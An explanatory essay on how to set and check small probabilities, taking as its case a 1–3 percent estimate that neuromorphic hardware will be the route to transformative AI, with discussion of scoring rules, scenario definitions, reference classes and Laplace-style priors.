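# Setting and revising small probabilities for unlikely routes to transformative AI

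## What an estimate of 1 to 3 percent says

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive or what kind of technology it will run on, so people who write about it often describe several scenarios and give each a probability. Scenarios near the bottom of these lists get 1, 2 or 3 percent. Probabilities this small are hard to justify, and the methods for setting them come from forecasting, statistics and the philosophy of probability.

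Neuromorphic computing, or hardware built on principles of the brain, is a typical case. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI and the long-run future, gives a headline estimate of a 1–3 percent chance that neuromorphic hardware will be the dominant approach when transformative AI arrives. The dominant approach today, the incumbent, is to train large neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections that each reduce the network's error. The wiki's page on neuromorphic hardware also divides the technology's future into five scenarios.

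| Scenario for neuromorphic hardware | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remains niche | 60% |
| Hybrid systems | 25% |
| Energy crisis forces a paradigm shift | 10% |
| Breakthrough enables transformative AI | 3% |
| Abandoned | 2% |

The rows add up to 100 percent. The fourth row is closest to the headline estimate and is at the top of its range. The rows are not cleanly separated, though, because an energy crisis could also put neuromorphic hardware ahead.

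### Where the number comes from

Ozzie Gooen created the site and founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that made software for numerical estimates. In posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gooen described the wiki as an experiment written entirely by language models, with heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The site is meant to represent roughly the median view among longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Claude estimates many of the percentages, and Gooen warned that any percentage without a citation might well be Claude's guess. When a reader asked about a 36 percent figure on a different page, Gooen traced it to a published report and added that the system normally does a decent job but that readers should be "a bit paranoid when it comes to specifics".

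It is also unclear who will update the number. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (June 2026), Gooen announced that the institute would do no new research and have no full-time employees, and that Gooen was leaving for a job at Google DeepMind. The announcement lists the projects that will continue and those that will close, but the wiki is on neither list.

The estimate of 1 to 3 percent could still be right, since a language model or a person thinking for ten minutes can make a sensible guess. But the figure isn't evidence about neuromorphic chips. Anyone who wants to know whether it is reasonable has to make the estimate again from the literature on the hardware.

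### Hardware and software modelled on the brain

A conventional computer keeps its data in memory and moves them to a separate processor for each calculation, which uses a lot of energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy for one 64-bit access to off-chip memory at about 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with only a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Neuromorphic designers try to avoid this transfer by placing memory and computation together. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that parts of an event-driven system can also stay inactive until a relevant signal occurs, and that an asynchronous system need not advance in lockstep. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe a neuromorphic chip with 152 small processing elements, each with 128 kilobytes of its own memory, that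 exchange short messages when an event occurs. The chip's baseline power is below a quarter of a watt.

These chips usually run spiking neural networks. In an ordinary neural network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number, and the computer does this for whole layers at once by multiplying large matrices. A spiking unit works more like a nerve cell. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, it keeps a running total that incoming pulses raise or lower and that drains away over time. When the total passes a threshold, the unit sends one brief pulse, called a spike, and starts again; otherwise it sends nothing. Since a spike is either there or not, the receiving unit only has to add a weight, where an ordinary unit has to multiply. Spiking networks are harder to train, however, because gradient descent works best on smooth responses and a spike is all or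 nothing. Each unit's state also depends on its own past, which makes it hard to compute many time steps in parallel. For these reasons, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) treats conventional spiking units as poorly suited to training large models. Its own design keeps a form of activity that engineers can expand into spikes when the trained model is in use.

Patel and Singh add that neuromorphic computing is not yet ready for production at the scale of the leading models, and that GPUs bring in roughly 80 percent of the revenue from AI accelerators. Both points support a low estimate. However, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*, compare the field to deep learning before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Deep learning had also had long periods of limited success, and AlexNet needed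 only two GPUs. They suggest that a neuromorphic breakthrough might also come from a small machine. Several of these researchers build neuromorphic systems, some of them at companies, so their optimism deserves less weight. Still, *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites work in which a language model on Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips used up to ten times less energy than on small GPUs meant for portable devices. That result is far from transformative AI, but it is enough to make an estimate of zero hard to defend.

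### Probability for something that happens once

Forecasters mostly treat the probability of a one-time event as a degree of belief, which philosophers call the subjective interpretation. Transformative AI will arrive for the first time at most once, and nobody can rerun history to count how often it arrives through neuromorphic chips. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check a 2 percent chance of rain by counting how often it rains over many days with that forecast.

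The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a bet to define degree of belief precisely. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a ticket pays $100 if neuromorphic hardware is dominant when transformative AI arrives, someone who gives that outcome a 2 percent probability would either buy or sell the ticket for $2. Someone who would buy it only at $1 or less and sell it only at $3 or more has an imprecise belief, and a range such as 1–3 percent is one way to write it down.

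Betting also shows why the rows of a table have to add up. Suppose a forecaster prices a ticket on the energy crisis at $10 and one on the breakthrough at $3, treats the two as mutually exclusive, but sells a ticket on "one or the other" for $11. An opponent can buy the combined ticket for $11 and sell the forecaster the two separate ones for $13. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the opponent keeps $2. Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book, and a person whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability is safe from it.

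Real bets have practical problems that are rather serious here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man in the UK who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, but he couldn't have spent the money if he had won. A bet on transformative AI has a milder form of the same problem, because money might be worth much more or much less to the winner in a world that had changed so much. The usual fix is to skip the actual bet and ask only what price the person considers fair.

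A bigger weakness is that consistency alone doesn't connect the numbers with the world. A forecaster could give neuromorphic hardware 95 percent, adjust all the other rows to match, and never fall to a Dutch book. The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the example of a person who takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. He argued that this person's best degree of belief that any one yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are. The modern word for this kind of agreement is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 2 percent of the events they give 2 percent happen, and likewise for the events at 10 percent, at 50 percent and so on. Calibration is therefore a test of a forecaster or a method over many forecasts, not of a single forecast.

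People can also score individual forecasts. The oldest rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Another rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Both rules are "proper", which means, as the survey *Forecasting* (2020) explains, that forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting the probability they believe.

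The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or *p* / (1 − *p*). One percent is odds of 1 to 99, 2 percent is 1 to 49, and 3 percent is about 1 to 32. Odds are useful for small probabilities because new evidence multiplies them. Going from 1 to 3 percent roughly triples the odds, so it takes evidence that is about three times as likely if the scenario is coming as if it isn't. Going from 50 to 52 percent is also a change of two percentage points, but it takes evidence that is only 1.08 times as likely.

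### Why small numbers need their own methods

Suppose a scenario would do 1,000 units of harm because nobody had prepared for it. The expected harm is the probability times the harm, so raising the probability from 1 to 3 percent triples the expected harm, from 10 units to 30. Raising the probability from 50 to 52 percent increases the expected harm by 4 percent, from 500 units to 520.

A change of two percentage points shifts expected harm by 20 units in both cases, but it changes decisions more often at the bottom of the scale. If a precaution costs 15 units and would prevent the harm entirely, it is worth buying at 3 percent but not at 1 percent, while at 50 or 52 percent it is worth buying either way. An error of two points would be excellent on a question near 50 percent, but on the neuromorphic question it is the whole width of the published range. A planner who spends in proportion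 to expected harm could therefore end up with a budget three times too large or three times too small.

The outcome will hardly help us find an error in such an estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives neuromorphic hardware a 1 percent chance of being the route to transformative AI, another gives it 3 percent, and transformative AI arrives on ordinary GPUs. The first gave this result a probability of 99 percent and the second 97 percent, so it favours the first by a factor of 1.02. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009, on a scale from 0 to 1. If transformative AI arrives on neuromorphic hardware instead, the result favours the second forecaster over the first by a factor of three, but it favours someone who said 30 percent over the first by a factor of thirty. We can't tell from a single surprise whether the right number was 3 or 30 percent, or whether something really improbable happened.

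Many forecasts can test a small probability better than one can, but the number has to be large. Suppose a forecaster gives the same small probability to each of a hundred independent events. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance that none of them happens is about 37 percent; if it is 3 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. Seeing none of them happen would therefore favor 1 percent over 3 percent, but would not rule out 3 percent. Few people have made a hundred forecasts about which technology will transform the economy.

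Seismologists face a clearer case of this problem, because most places have no large earthquake in most periods. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) used simulations with 2,000 to 20,000 bins, or cells of the forecast, to examine how often different scoring rules could rank one forecast above another when the true chance of an event in each bin was 1 in 1,000. The paper recommends checking, before anyone looks at the observations, whether the expected amount of data could tell the forecasts apart. The neuromorphic estimate is expected to yield only one outcome, possibly decades away, which is too little data to distinguish between competing estimates.

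The choice of scoring rule also matters for probabilities this small. *The problem with the Brier score* compares two wrong forecasts for an event whose true probability is 1 in 10. One forecaster says zero and the other says 1 in 4. Their average Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the forecaster who declared the event impossible gets the better score. The paper concludes that nobody should use the Brier score to choose between forecasts, because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. That goes somewhat too far, since a forecaster who said 1 in 10 would still beat both. But the complaint does apply to the usual situation, in which every available forecast is somewhat wrong. The logarithmic rule, by contrast, gives an infinite penalty when an event happens after a forecast of zero. A probability of exactly zero also stays at zero under Bayes' rule, whatever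 anyone discovers later.

### The order of the work

Because the outcome provides so little evidence about whether the estimate was sound, the forecaster has to do most of the checking while making it. The first step is to define "dominant approach" and "transformative AI", because each can mean several things, and a change of meaning can easily triple a probability this small. The next is to look at how often a challenger technology has overtaken an established one in comparable circumstances. Only then does it make sense to examine the conditions that make this particular scenario more or less likely, such as scarce electricity or a better way to train spiking networks, because a forecaster who starts with those conditions tends to be swayed by the most vivid story.

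Other people and AI systems can then offer their own judgments, ideally before seeing anyone else's figure, to correct for what one forecaster has missed. Next, the forecaster checks the result against track records and known errors of reasoning, and states in advance which events would change it and by how much. Finally, the forecaster publishes the number with its definition, date and reasons, and shows how much of the expected harm comes from the unlikely routes.

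## Defining the scenario so that it can have a probability

"Neuromorphic breakthrough" could mean a record-setting chip in one laboratory or a complete change in how companies build AI. Two people who agree about everything in the hardware literature can therefore still give it very different probabilities. A forecaster can prevent this by stating the event, the deadline, the condition (what the forecast takes for granted), and who will decide whether the event happened and by what test.

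### Happening and happening first

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has a question with the same structure as the neuromorphic one. In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), forecasters estimate the probability that brain emulation, the direct simulation of a human brain on a computer, will produce human-level digital intelligence before any other method.

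The emulated human has to be functioning, lasting and sane, and has to arrive before any other digital system that equals or surpasses "most or all" core human cognitive capabilities. "Most" and "all" are very different standards, so the judge would still have a lot to decide. If neither kind of system exists by the deadline, the start of 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous, so forecasters are in effect assuming that one of them will arrive by then. Metaculus added this rule in October 2018. Before that, the same outcome would have counted as a "no".

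That edit changed the right answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that some human-level system will arrive before 2060, and a 2 percent chance that emulation will be first if one does. The forecaster should answer 1.4 percent under the old wording and 2 percent under the new one.

In December 2024 the combined forecast on Metaculus was 1.5 percent, with a range of 1 to 3 percent. By October 2025 it was 1.3 percent, from 434 forecasters. These numbers are about as low as the neuromorphic estimate. On a separate question, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), the combined estimate was November 2073. Forecasters apparently think that emulation could well happen this century but are nearly certain that something else will happen first.

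A condition can change a probability much more than this. *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a tiny play-money market, stood at 38 percent, nearly thirty times the Metaculus figure. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The Metaculus figure is so small because brain emulation has to compete with AGI, and the condition removes that competition until 2053. A few traders using play money aren't good evidence about brain emulation, and the market's wording is ambiguous. The title makes the absence of AGI a condition, while the description could make it part of what has to happen. If AGI arrived in 2035, the market should be void under the first interpretation and resolve as "no" under the second.

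### Four readings of the neuromorphic scenario

People who talk about a neuromorphic breakthrough could have any of these claims in mind:

- The first transformative AI system runs mainly on neuromorphic hardware.
- Neuromorphic hardware is dominant by 2040.
- Neuromorphic hardware contributes materially to the first transformative AI system.
- A neuromorphic breakthrough happens, but the incumbent approach reaches transformative AI first.

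It helps to try them on some invented futures.

| What happens | Runs mainly on it | Dominant by 2040 | Contributes materially | Breakthrough, but incumbent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic chips take over around 2030 and produce transformative AI in 2035 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPUs produce transformative AI in 2035, and neuromorphic chips take over by 2039 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
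| GPUs still dominate in 2040, but neuromorphic chips produce transformative AI in 2050 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| In 2035, a company trains the first transformative system on GPUs and runs it on neuromorphic chips | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

If every future that fits one description also fits a second, the second must be at least as probable. A system that runs mainly on neuromorphic hardware also gets a material contribution from it, so "contributes materially" must be at least as probable as "runs mainly on it". "Runs mainly on it" and "incumbent first" exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent. Someone asked only "Will there be a neuromorphic breakthrough?" may count both neuromorphic hardware reaching transformative AI first and a breakthrough that comes too late. If they give the first 2 percent and the second 15 percent, their answer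 should be at least 17 percent.

"Dominant by 2040" has no fixed place in this order because, in the table, neuromorphic chips can dominate by 2040 without producing the first transformative system, and vice versa.

This may explain an apparent contradiction in the Longterm Wiki. Its headline range of 1–3 percent is for the time when transformative AI arrives, but another page gives 2–5 percent for 2040. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2040, and a 2 percent chance of coming through neuromorphic hardware whenever it arrives. If it arrives before 2040, even on GPUs, it might help design much better neuromorphic chips, so we could give those chips a 5 percent chance of being dominant in 2040. Otherwise, we could give them 2 percent. Their overall chance of being dominant in 2040 is then 3.5 percent, which fits the wiki's higher range,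 while the 2 percent chance that transformative AI comes through neuromorphic hardware fits the lower one.

The two ranges are harder to reconcile if 2–5 percent is the chance that transformative AI both arrives by 2040 and comes through neuromorphic hardware. It can't be more likely to arrive that way by 2040 than to arrive that way at any time, so 4 or 5 percent would contradict the other page.

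### Hybrids

The last row of the table describes a plausible future and is the hardest to classify. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and then run it many times, which is called inference. Neuromorphic chips look much more promising for inference than for training. SpikingBrain2.0, which introduces spikes only after training, already follows this pattern to some extent.

The researchers Can Rager and Kyle Webster argue that neuromorphic hardware may play a significant role in the deployment of AI, because conventional processors are limited in energy efficiency and speed. But according to a summary of their study, *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, they conclude that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices, the type of neuromorphic hardware they examined, than from conventional architectures, citing the heavy investment in standard chips and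 the difficulty of manufacturing the devices. They still expect neuromorphic devices to be the first choice for specialized equipment that has to work on little power. So they too could reasonably give a low probability to "runs mainly on it", if that includes training, and a much higher one to "contributes materially".

Whether hybrids count can affect the probability more than any fact about the chips. A reader of the wiki's table who counts every hybrid as a neuromorphic success gets 28 percent instead of 3 percent.

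"Dominant" has a similar problem unless the scenario specifies a domain. In *Unconventional Computing*, a ten-year outlook from the Geneva foundation GESDA, neuromorphic computing becomes the dominant framework for embodied AI, which includes robots. That could happen while GPUs still fill the data centers that train the largest models. Some people also use "neuromorphic AI" for software modelled on the brain, whatever chips it runs on. Someone using that definition might give the scenario more than 50 percent, but their number would not be comparable with the wiki's.

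### Who decides, and what exactly they decide

Even a clearly defined event needs a workable test of whether it has happened. "Breakthrough" is a poor test because judging how mature a neuromorphic approach is takes more than a single measure of performance, as Kudithipudi and colleagues point out. A panel of experts could decide instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, tried this and made an instructive mistake.

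In June 2025 the institute launched a regular survey of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three waves. For one question, the panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent.

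The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. In the comments on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader objected that nobody had asked the panelists for a probability. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the text to read that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

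The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Averaged over both cases, the panelist should expect 22.5 percent of the panel to choose "rapid." Someone who gives an answer close to the reported average could therefore believe the actual probability is less than half that.

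For a scenario as unlikely as the neuromorphic one, the distortion would be worse. Suppose a panelist gives it a 2 percent probability, and expects 90 percent of the panel to recognize it if it happens and 5 percent to report it if it doesn't. That panelist should predict that 6.7 percent of the panel will report it, which is more than three times their own probability. Most of that 6.7 percent comes from the expected mistakes of other panelists.

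The institute had a good reason to involve the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. Its later wording keeps that advantage. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. The median expert answered 80 percent.

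This is a much better question because it calls for a probability and specifies an event, a deadline and a judge. The answer still includes the chance that the panel gets it wrong, but a few eccentric votes now matter only if the panel is closely divided. However, the article's wording is still loose elsewhere. A footnote describes the standard as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

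### Lists of pathways

A forecaster who takes a scenario from a published list also has to check how the list separates it from the others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger scale, a change of paradigm, groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. It mentions neuromorphic hardware and spiking neurons as possible parts of a paradigm shift. It classifies changes such as continual learning, which many researchers are already working on with the largest models, as evolutions of the current paradigm.

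These pathways can run in parallel and strengthen one another. If AI agents designed a neuromorphic chip that led to superintelligence, that would be both AI improving AI and a paradigm shift, so the probabilities of the four pathways could add up to well over 100 percent. The boundary between shifts and evolutions could also move, because it depends partly on how many people work on a topic. Neuromorphic hardware might stop being a "shift" if the leading companies took it up. And since the report is about what follows AGI, a neuromorphic shift on this pathway would often mean that the incumbent approach had reached AGI first. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, but they warn against dismissing them for that reason.

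Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) took a more systematic approach in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They began with nine yes-or-no questions, most with a measurable threshold, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and after consulting experts arrived at five scenarios with two endings each.

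Despite its careful thresholds, the Centre for Future Generations defines a narrow American lead over China inconsistently. In its account of the method, it first defines the lead as less than one year. Later, when it explains why a narrow lead rules out one developer being a year ahead of everyone else, it describes the lead as at least one year. Under the first definition, an American developer couldn't be a year ahead of everyone else. Under the second, an American developer with that lead would satisfy both conditions, so there would be no reason to discard the combination.

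The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. Probabilities would have been awkward anyway, because the five scenarios don't cover every possibility and their probabilities wouldn't add up to 100 percent. For example, the team left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse because that case was less relevant to policy, and said explicitly that this was not because it was unlikely. Also, none of the nine questions concerns the type of chip, so a neuromorphic system could appear in several of the scenarios.

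For the neuromorphic case, a single yes-or-no question avoids these overlaps.

### The scenario from here on

The running scenario now has this definition:

> The first transformative AI system depends on neuromorphic hardware for most of its training and operation.

The event requires neuromorphic hardware to do most of the computing, meaning more than half of the work in training and, separately, more than half in operation. A system trained on GPUs and run on neuromorphic chips therefore doesn't count. The hardware has to combine memory with computation and be active only when signals arrive, so brain-inspired software on GPUs doesn't count either.

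The unit used to measure each type of chip's share of the work also matters. Suppose neuromorphic chips use 10 megawatt-hours in training a system and GPUs use 30, but the neuromorphic chips need only a tenth as much energy for the same work. The neuromorphic chips then use 25 percent of the energy but do 77 percent of the work. The fairer measure is the amount of GPU computing needed to do the same work.

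**Deadline and condition.** The probability assumes that transformative AI arrives before 2100. If it doesn't, the forecast is void.

A panel of AI researchers, hardware engineers and economists decides by majority vote whether the scenario occurred, once the economic change is clear. The panel also has to identify the first transformative system, which may be difficult because a change as large as the industrial revolution takes time and could come from several systems at once. If several systems caused the change, the panel applies the test to them together.

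## Finding a starting number from past cases

A base rate is how often an event happened in a set of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. If 5 of 100 comparable challengers had displaced an established technology, the base rate would be 5 percent, and a forecaster would need a reason to give the next challenger a higher or lower probability. The neuromorphic scenario has no obvious reference class because it involves a new kind of chip, a new way of doing AI and a very large technological change, and each of these would be compared with different past cases.

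The starting number matters more here than in most forecasting, because little later evidence will be available to correct it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) make the same point about estimates of the risk of human extinction in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, and give an example of how widely such estimates can differ. Two groups estimated the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection is followed by a failure of biosecurity, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

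### Three sets of past cases

The first set is computing hardware. Since engineers built the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945, there have been three takeovers: transistors replaced vacuum tubes, a newer type of transistor called the MOSFET replaced the bipolar type, and GPUs replaced general-purpose processors for AI. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula for turning such a count into a forecast. After *S* events in *T* years, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S*+1). Three takeovers in 81 years give a 37 percent chance of at least one more within ten years.

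But that is the chance that *some* challenger takes over. Neuromorphic chips compete with optical processors, quantum computers and many specialized but more conventional designs. If there are ten serious challengers and each is equally likely to win, neuromorphic hardware has a 3.7 percent chance. Ten is a guess, and a proper base rate would need a list of every challenger, including failures that few people remember.

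The natural year to start counting takeovers in AI research is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. One could count two since then: statistical learning displaced hand-written rules, and deep learning displaced most other methods after 2012. The same formula then gives a 33 percent chance of another within ten years, or 41 percent if the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also counts. Assuming ten challengers again, neuromorphic hardware gets 3 or 4 percent. This reference class probably gives too high an estimate, because a new method can spread quickly if it runs on chips that people already own, as AlexNet did, while a new kind of chip also needs factories and software.

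The third set is abrupt jumps in technological trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measured how many years ahead of its trend each advance arrived. Suppose a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then grew by 200 units in five years. It made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years and "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

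Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. The average trend had these jumps at a rate of 0.1 percent per year, or about 1 percent per decade. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a lower rate of about 0.02 percent per year, or 0.2 percent per decade, mainly because some trends go back thousands of years with poor data.

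AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it regards its frequencies as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. It judges that 12 had a big jump and guesses that about a third of those would pass the stricter AI Impacts test, which is roughly 10 percent of the 50. The technologies that jumped took 88 years on average to do so, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that will jump at some point. Multiplying by the 10 percent that jump gives 0.1 percent a year for a technology we know nothing about. That matches the AI Impacts average, but I wouldn't read much into the match.

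 Counting from the first mention of each technology instead gives an average wait of 1,055 years, which would lower the rate about tenfold.

A large jump in performance is also different from a takeover of the field. AI Impacts found that even AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image-recognition errors, although it had only two earlier years of competition data for comparison. A neuromorphic chip, on the other hand, could make a century's progress in energy efficiency and remain a niche product.

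| Past cases | Event | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, 3 takeovers since 1945 | Any challenger takes over | 37% |
| AI research, 2 takeovers since 1956 | Any new approach takes over | 33% |
| AI Impacts, average over trends | Large, robust jump in one trend | 1% |
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | Jump in one trend | 0.2% |

The highest figure is almost 200 times the lowest. Much of this spread comes from the rows describing different events, so a forecaster should convert them to the same event before blending them. With ten challengers, the first two rows become 3.7 and 3.3 percent. For the third, we could treat 1 percent as the chance that neuromorphic chips overtake GPUs. The hardware cases should get the most weight because their obstacles are the most similar. Giving them 60 percent of the weight, and the other two 20 percent each, gives 3.1 percent. With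 thirty challengers, the same weights give 1.2 percent, so the guess about the number of challengers matters at least as much as the weights.

### An event that has never happened

A takeover still isn't transformative AI, which neuromorphic hardware has never produced. If we count from 1990, when the engineer Carver Mead published an influential paper on neuromorphic electronics, there have been no successes in 36 years. Dividing zero successes by 36 years gives a forecast of zero, which can't be right for something that might be possible.

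The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem. His method assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. A forecaster can represent beliefs about *p* by a curve proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), where a larger *b* puts more belief on small values of *p*. The average value of *p* under this curve, 1/(1 + *b*), is the forecaster's estimate of the chance of success in the first year.

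A year without success has probability 1 − *p*, so by Bayes' rule each failed year multiplies the curve by 1 − *p*. After *n* failed years, the curve has the same shape as before, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/(1 + *b* + *n*), and the chance of failing in each of the next *m* years is

(*b*+*n*)/(*b*+*n*+1) × (*b*+*n*+1)/(*b*+*n*+2) × … × (*b*+*n*+*m*−1)/(*b*+*n*+*m*).

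Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*b*+*n*)/(*b*+*n*+*m*). Subtracting this from 1 gives the rule:

> Chance of success in the next *m* years = *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

In effect, *b* is a number of imaginary failed years that the forecaster adds to the real ones.

Laplace's own rule sets *b* to 1, which makes every value of *p* equally plausible. After 36 years without success, it gives neuromorphic hardware a chance of 10/47, or about 21 percent, of producing transformative AI in the next ten years. This is much too high. In 1990 the same rule would have given it a 50 percent chance in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces the problem to the flat curve, on which *p* is as likely to be between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many things succeed only in rare circumstances, so the first range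 should get more probability.

The result of Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. The rule gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade if one trial is a decade, but 48 percent if one trial is a year. Their formula gives the same answer whichever unit is used. For the neuromorphic case, however, it gives 10/46, or 22 percent, so the main problem remains. They warn that the formula gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

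A lower first-year chance fixes this. If it is 1 in 300, *b* is 299 and the ten-year chance is 10/345, or about 2.9 percent. The 36 failed years barely change the result, which would be 3.2 percent without them. Counting from 2012, the year of AlexNet, also changes it little, to 3.1 percent, whereas the estimate from Laplace's rule would jump to 40 percent.

The formula's result depends mostly on the first-year chance the forecaster assumes, so choosing that number is the most important step. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 leads to 6.9 percent, and 1 in 1,000 leads to 1.0 percent.

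### Davidson's first-year chance

The best-known attempt to find a starting number for AI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The report estimates the chance of AGI by 2036. A prior is a probability that a forecaster holds before considering some body of evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they are based on past cases and the failure to build AGI so far, but not on what AI systems can already do.

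| Davidson's reference class | First-year chance of AGI |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes such as the atomic bomb, antibiotics and the moon landing, which took 78 years on average. Taken at face value, these cases suggest a first-year chance between 1/100 and 1/50. But AGI may be harder than these projects, and the list leaves out those that failed. Davidson cut the estimate by a factor of three for the missing failures alone. The cautious figure of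 1/300 implies a 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years.

The second class is a check on the method, because a forecaster who gave every ambitious project a high chance would be predicting an implausible number of transformative technologies in the next decade. The third sets a ceiling, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind. The conjectures have the best data but are the least similar to AGI.

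Davidson chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, 1/300 gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule. The report's overall estimate was 8 percent, partly because Davidson also counted trials by growth in research effort and computing power, which were both increasing quickly.

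Applying 1/300 to neuromorphic hardware is generous, because Davidson chose it for AGI by any route. Also, much neuromorphic research aims at sensors and low-power devices, so a year of it counts as less than a full year of trying to build transformative AI.

In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the announcement of the report, one reader still preferred Laplace's rule. Davidson agreed that the optimism of AI's founders was some reason for a high first-year chance, but not for 50 percent. He added that a more optimistic starting point can lead to a lower forecast, which is also true for neuromorphic hardware. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that this route to transformative AI is impossible, and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Because Laplace's rule gives early success a high probability, 36 years of failure raise the probability of "impossible"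 to 90 percent, and the ten-year chance falls to 2.1 percent. If the forecaster starts with a first-year chance of 1/100 instead, the probability of "impossible" rises only to 25 percent and the ten-year chance is 5.1 percent.

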